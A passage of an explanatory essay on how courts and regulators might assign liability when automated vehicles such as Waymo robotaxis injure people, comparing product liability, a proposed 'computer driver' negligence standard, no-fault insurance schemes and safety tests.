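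In a product liability case, many American courts require the family to propose a better design. The family might propose limiting the car to 12 mph beside double-parked vehicles when children are arriving at a school. Experts would then argue about how often the software would apply the limit by mistake and what other risks the limit would create. Hiring them could cost far more than the damages for a minor injury, so a family with a good claim might not find a lawyer willing to take it.

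To decide negligence, the jury could watch the video and judge whether 17 mph was too fast for that street at that time. It wouldn't need to know how the software chose the speed.

Judging a car's driving and judging its design can lead to different verdicts. A car might make a careless mistake that no reasonable alternative design would have prevented. It might also drive as well as any careful human and still be defective, for instance if the company left out a cheap sensor that would have detected a child behind an SUV.

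A new EU Product Liability Directive will soon give European claimants some help with the cost of proving a defect. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. A court may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Liability will still depend on whether the product was defective, however, and a single instance of bad driving may not be enough to show that.

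### The computer driver

Negligence looks like the simpler claim, but it traditionally concerns the conduct of a person or a company, and nobody was driving. The family could argue that Waymo's engineers had been negligent, but that would still require expensive experts to examine the software.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer specialising in automated vehicle safety, proposed in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) that the law recognise a "computer driver". It would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. Driving that would be negligent for a human would also be negligent for the computer, and the manufacturer would pay the damages. The computer wouldn't become a legal person or need money of its own. Claimants could still bring product liability claims for faults that the comparison with a human driver missed.

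Negligence law already judges conduct by an external standard, much as the British careless driving test does, so a court could apply that standard to a video of a robotaxi. This answers the objection that a computer can't be careless because it has no mind.

Some mistakes would still be hard to compare with anything a human does. If a car stops on a motorway because its camera has mistaken the moon for a traffic light, it is better to ask whether a careful person would have stopped there, which is easy to answer. Asking whether a careful person would have made the same error seems odd.

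A more serious objection from manufacturers is that they might lose case after case even if their fleets have far fewer crashes than human drivers, because each trial concerns only the crash that happened and not the ones the fleet avoided. Companies might then delay cars that would save lives.

A safer fleet would face fewer claims. If human drivers carelessly injure 100 people over a certain distance and an automated fleet injures 20, the manufacturer would pay for 20 injuries, while the drivers and their insurers would have paid for 100. One company would bear the costs, but it could spread them among its passengers through fares. A good overall record doesn't excuse a human driver who injures someone, and it is hard to see why it should excuse a company.

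The human benchmark might also be too low, as critics of the British one argue. A negligence standard based on human drivers would not hold a manufacturer liable when its car failed to avoid a crash that only a computer could have avoided. Product liability could cover some of these cases, though with the same expense as before.

The American legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would avoid the comparison. In 2019, they proposed that once highly automated vehicles are common, manufacturers should pay for injuries arising from their operation without proof of a defect or careless driving. British law takes part of this approach. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

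Such schemes pay victims promptly, which is a strong argument for them, but nobody has to establish whether the car drove badly unless the insurer decides it's worth suing the manufacturer. For ordinary injuries, the British arrangement seems better for the victim than the computer driver approach, but engineers would learn more from a negligence case.

### From verdicts to design rules

What engineers learn from a case depends on the verdict. If a jury in the Santa Monica example found 17 mph careless, engineers would know that it was too fast for that street, but not which speed would have been acceptable. Several cases could narrow the range. If juries excused cars travelling at 10 and 12 mph past hidden pavements near schools and blamed those at 15 and 17 mph, a developer could reasonably choose 12 mph as the limit for such places.

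Most claims settle, often confidentially, and American juries don't usually explain their verdicts. British judges give written reasons, which would be more useful, but few such cases may reach them because the insurer has a duty to pay. A regulator could learn more from both systems by requiring companies to report the vehicle's speed, the view ahead and the outcome for each claim.

A product liability verdict can be closer to a design rule, because the claimant has usually described an alternative design. An engineer can implement a 12 mph limit beside double-parked cars, for example, but that limit may not suit another company's system. A system that runs on a single AI model may have no separate speed rule to change, in which case its developer would have to retrain the model and then test whether its behaviour had changed.

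Criminal verdicts are likely to be the least helpful. They are rare and focus on individual guilt, and employees who fear prosecution have good reason to say little about what went wrong. Britain's Act provides for inspectors who, like air accident investigators, will investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. Engineers are more likely to speak openly to them.

Police notices contain little reasoning, but they are easy to issue and can accumulate quickly. Repeated incidents helped Waymo in a similar way. A single car passing a bus could have been a freak event, but in October 2025 the company's engineers analysed a rise in such events, found the two conflicting aims, and then put them in the right order.

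NHTSA could turn that repair into a test for every manufacturer. In the test, a bus stops on a track with its signals on, and a second bus waits behind the automated car. The car must stay still until the signals go off. The test needs only a clock and a speed sensor, so it could probably satisfy even the *Chrysler* court's idea of an objective standard. But the car in the January incident might have passed, because its software stopped for the bus. The test would have to include the remote assistant to catch what went wrong in that incident.
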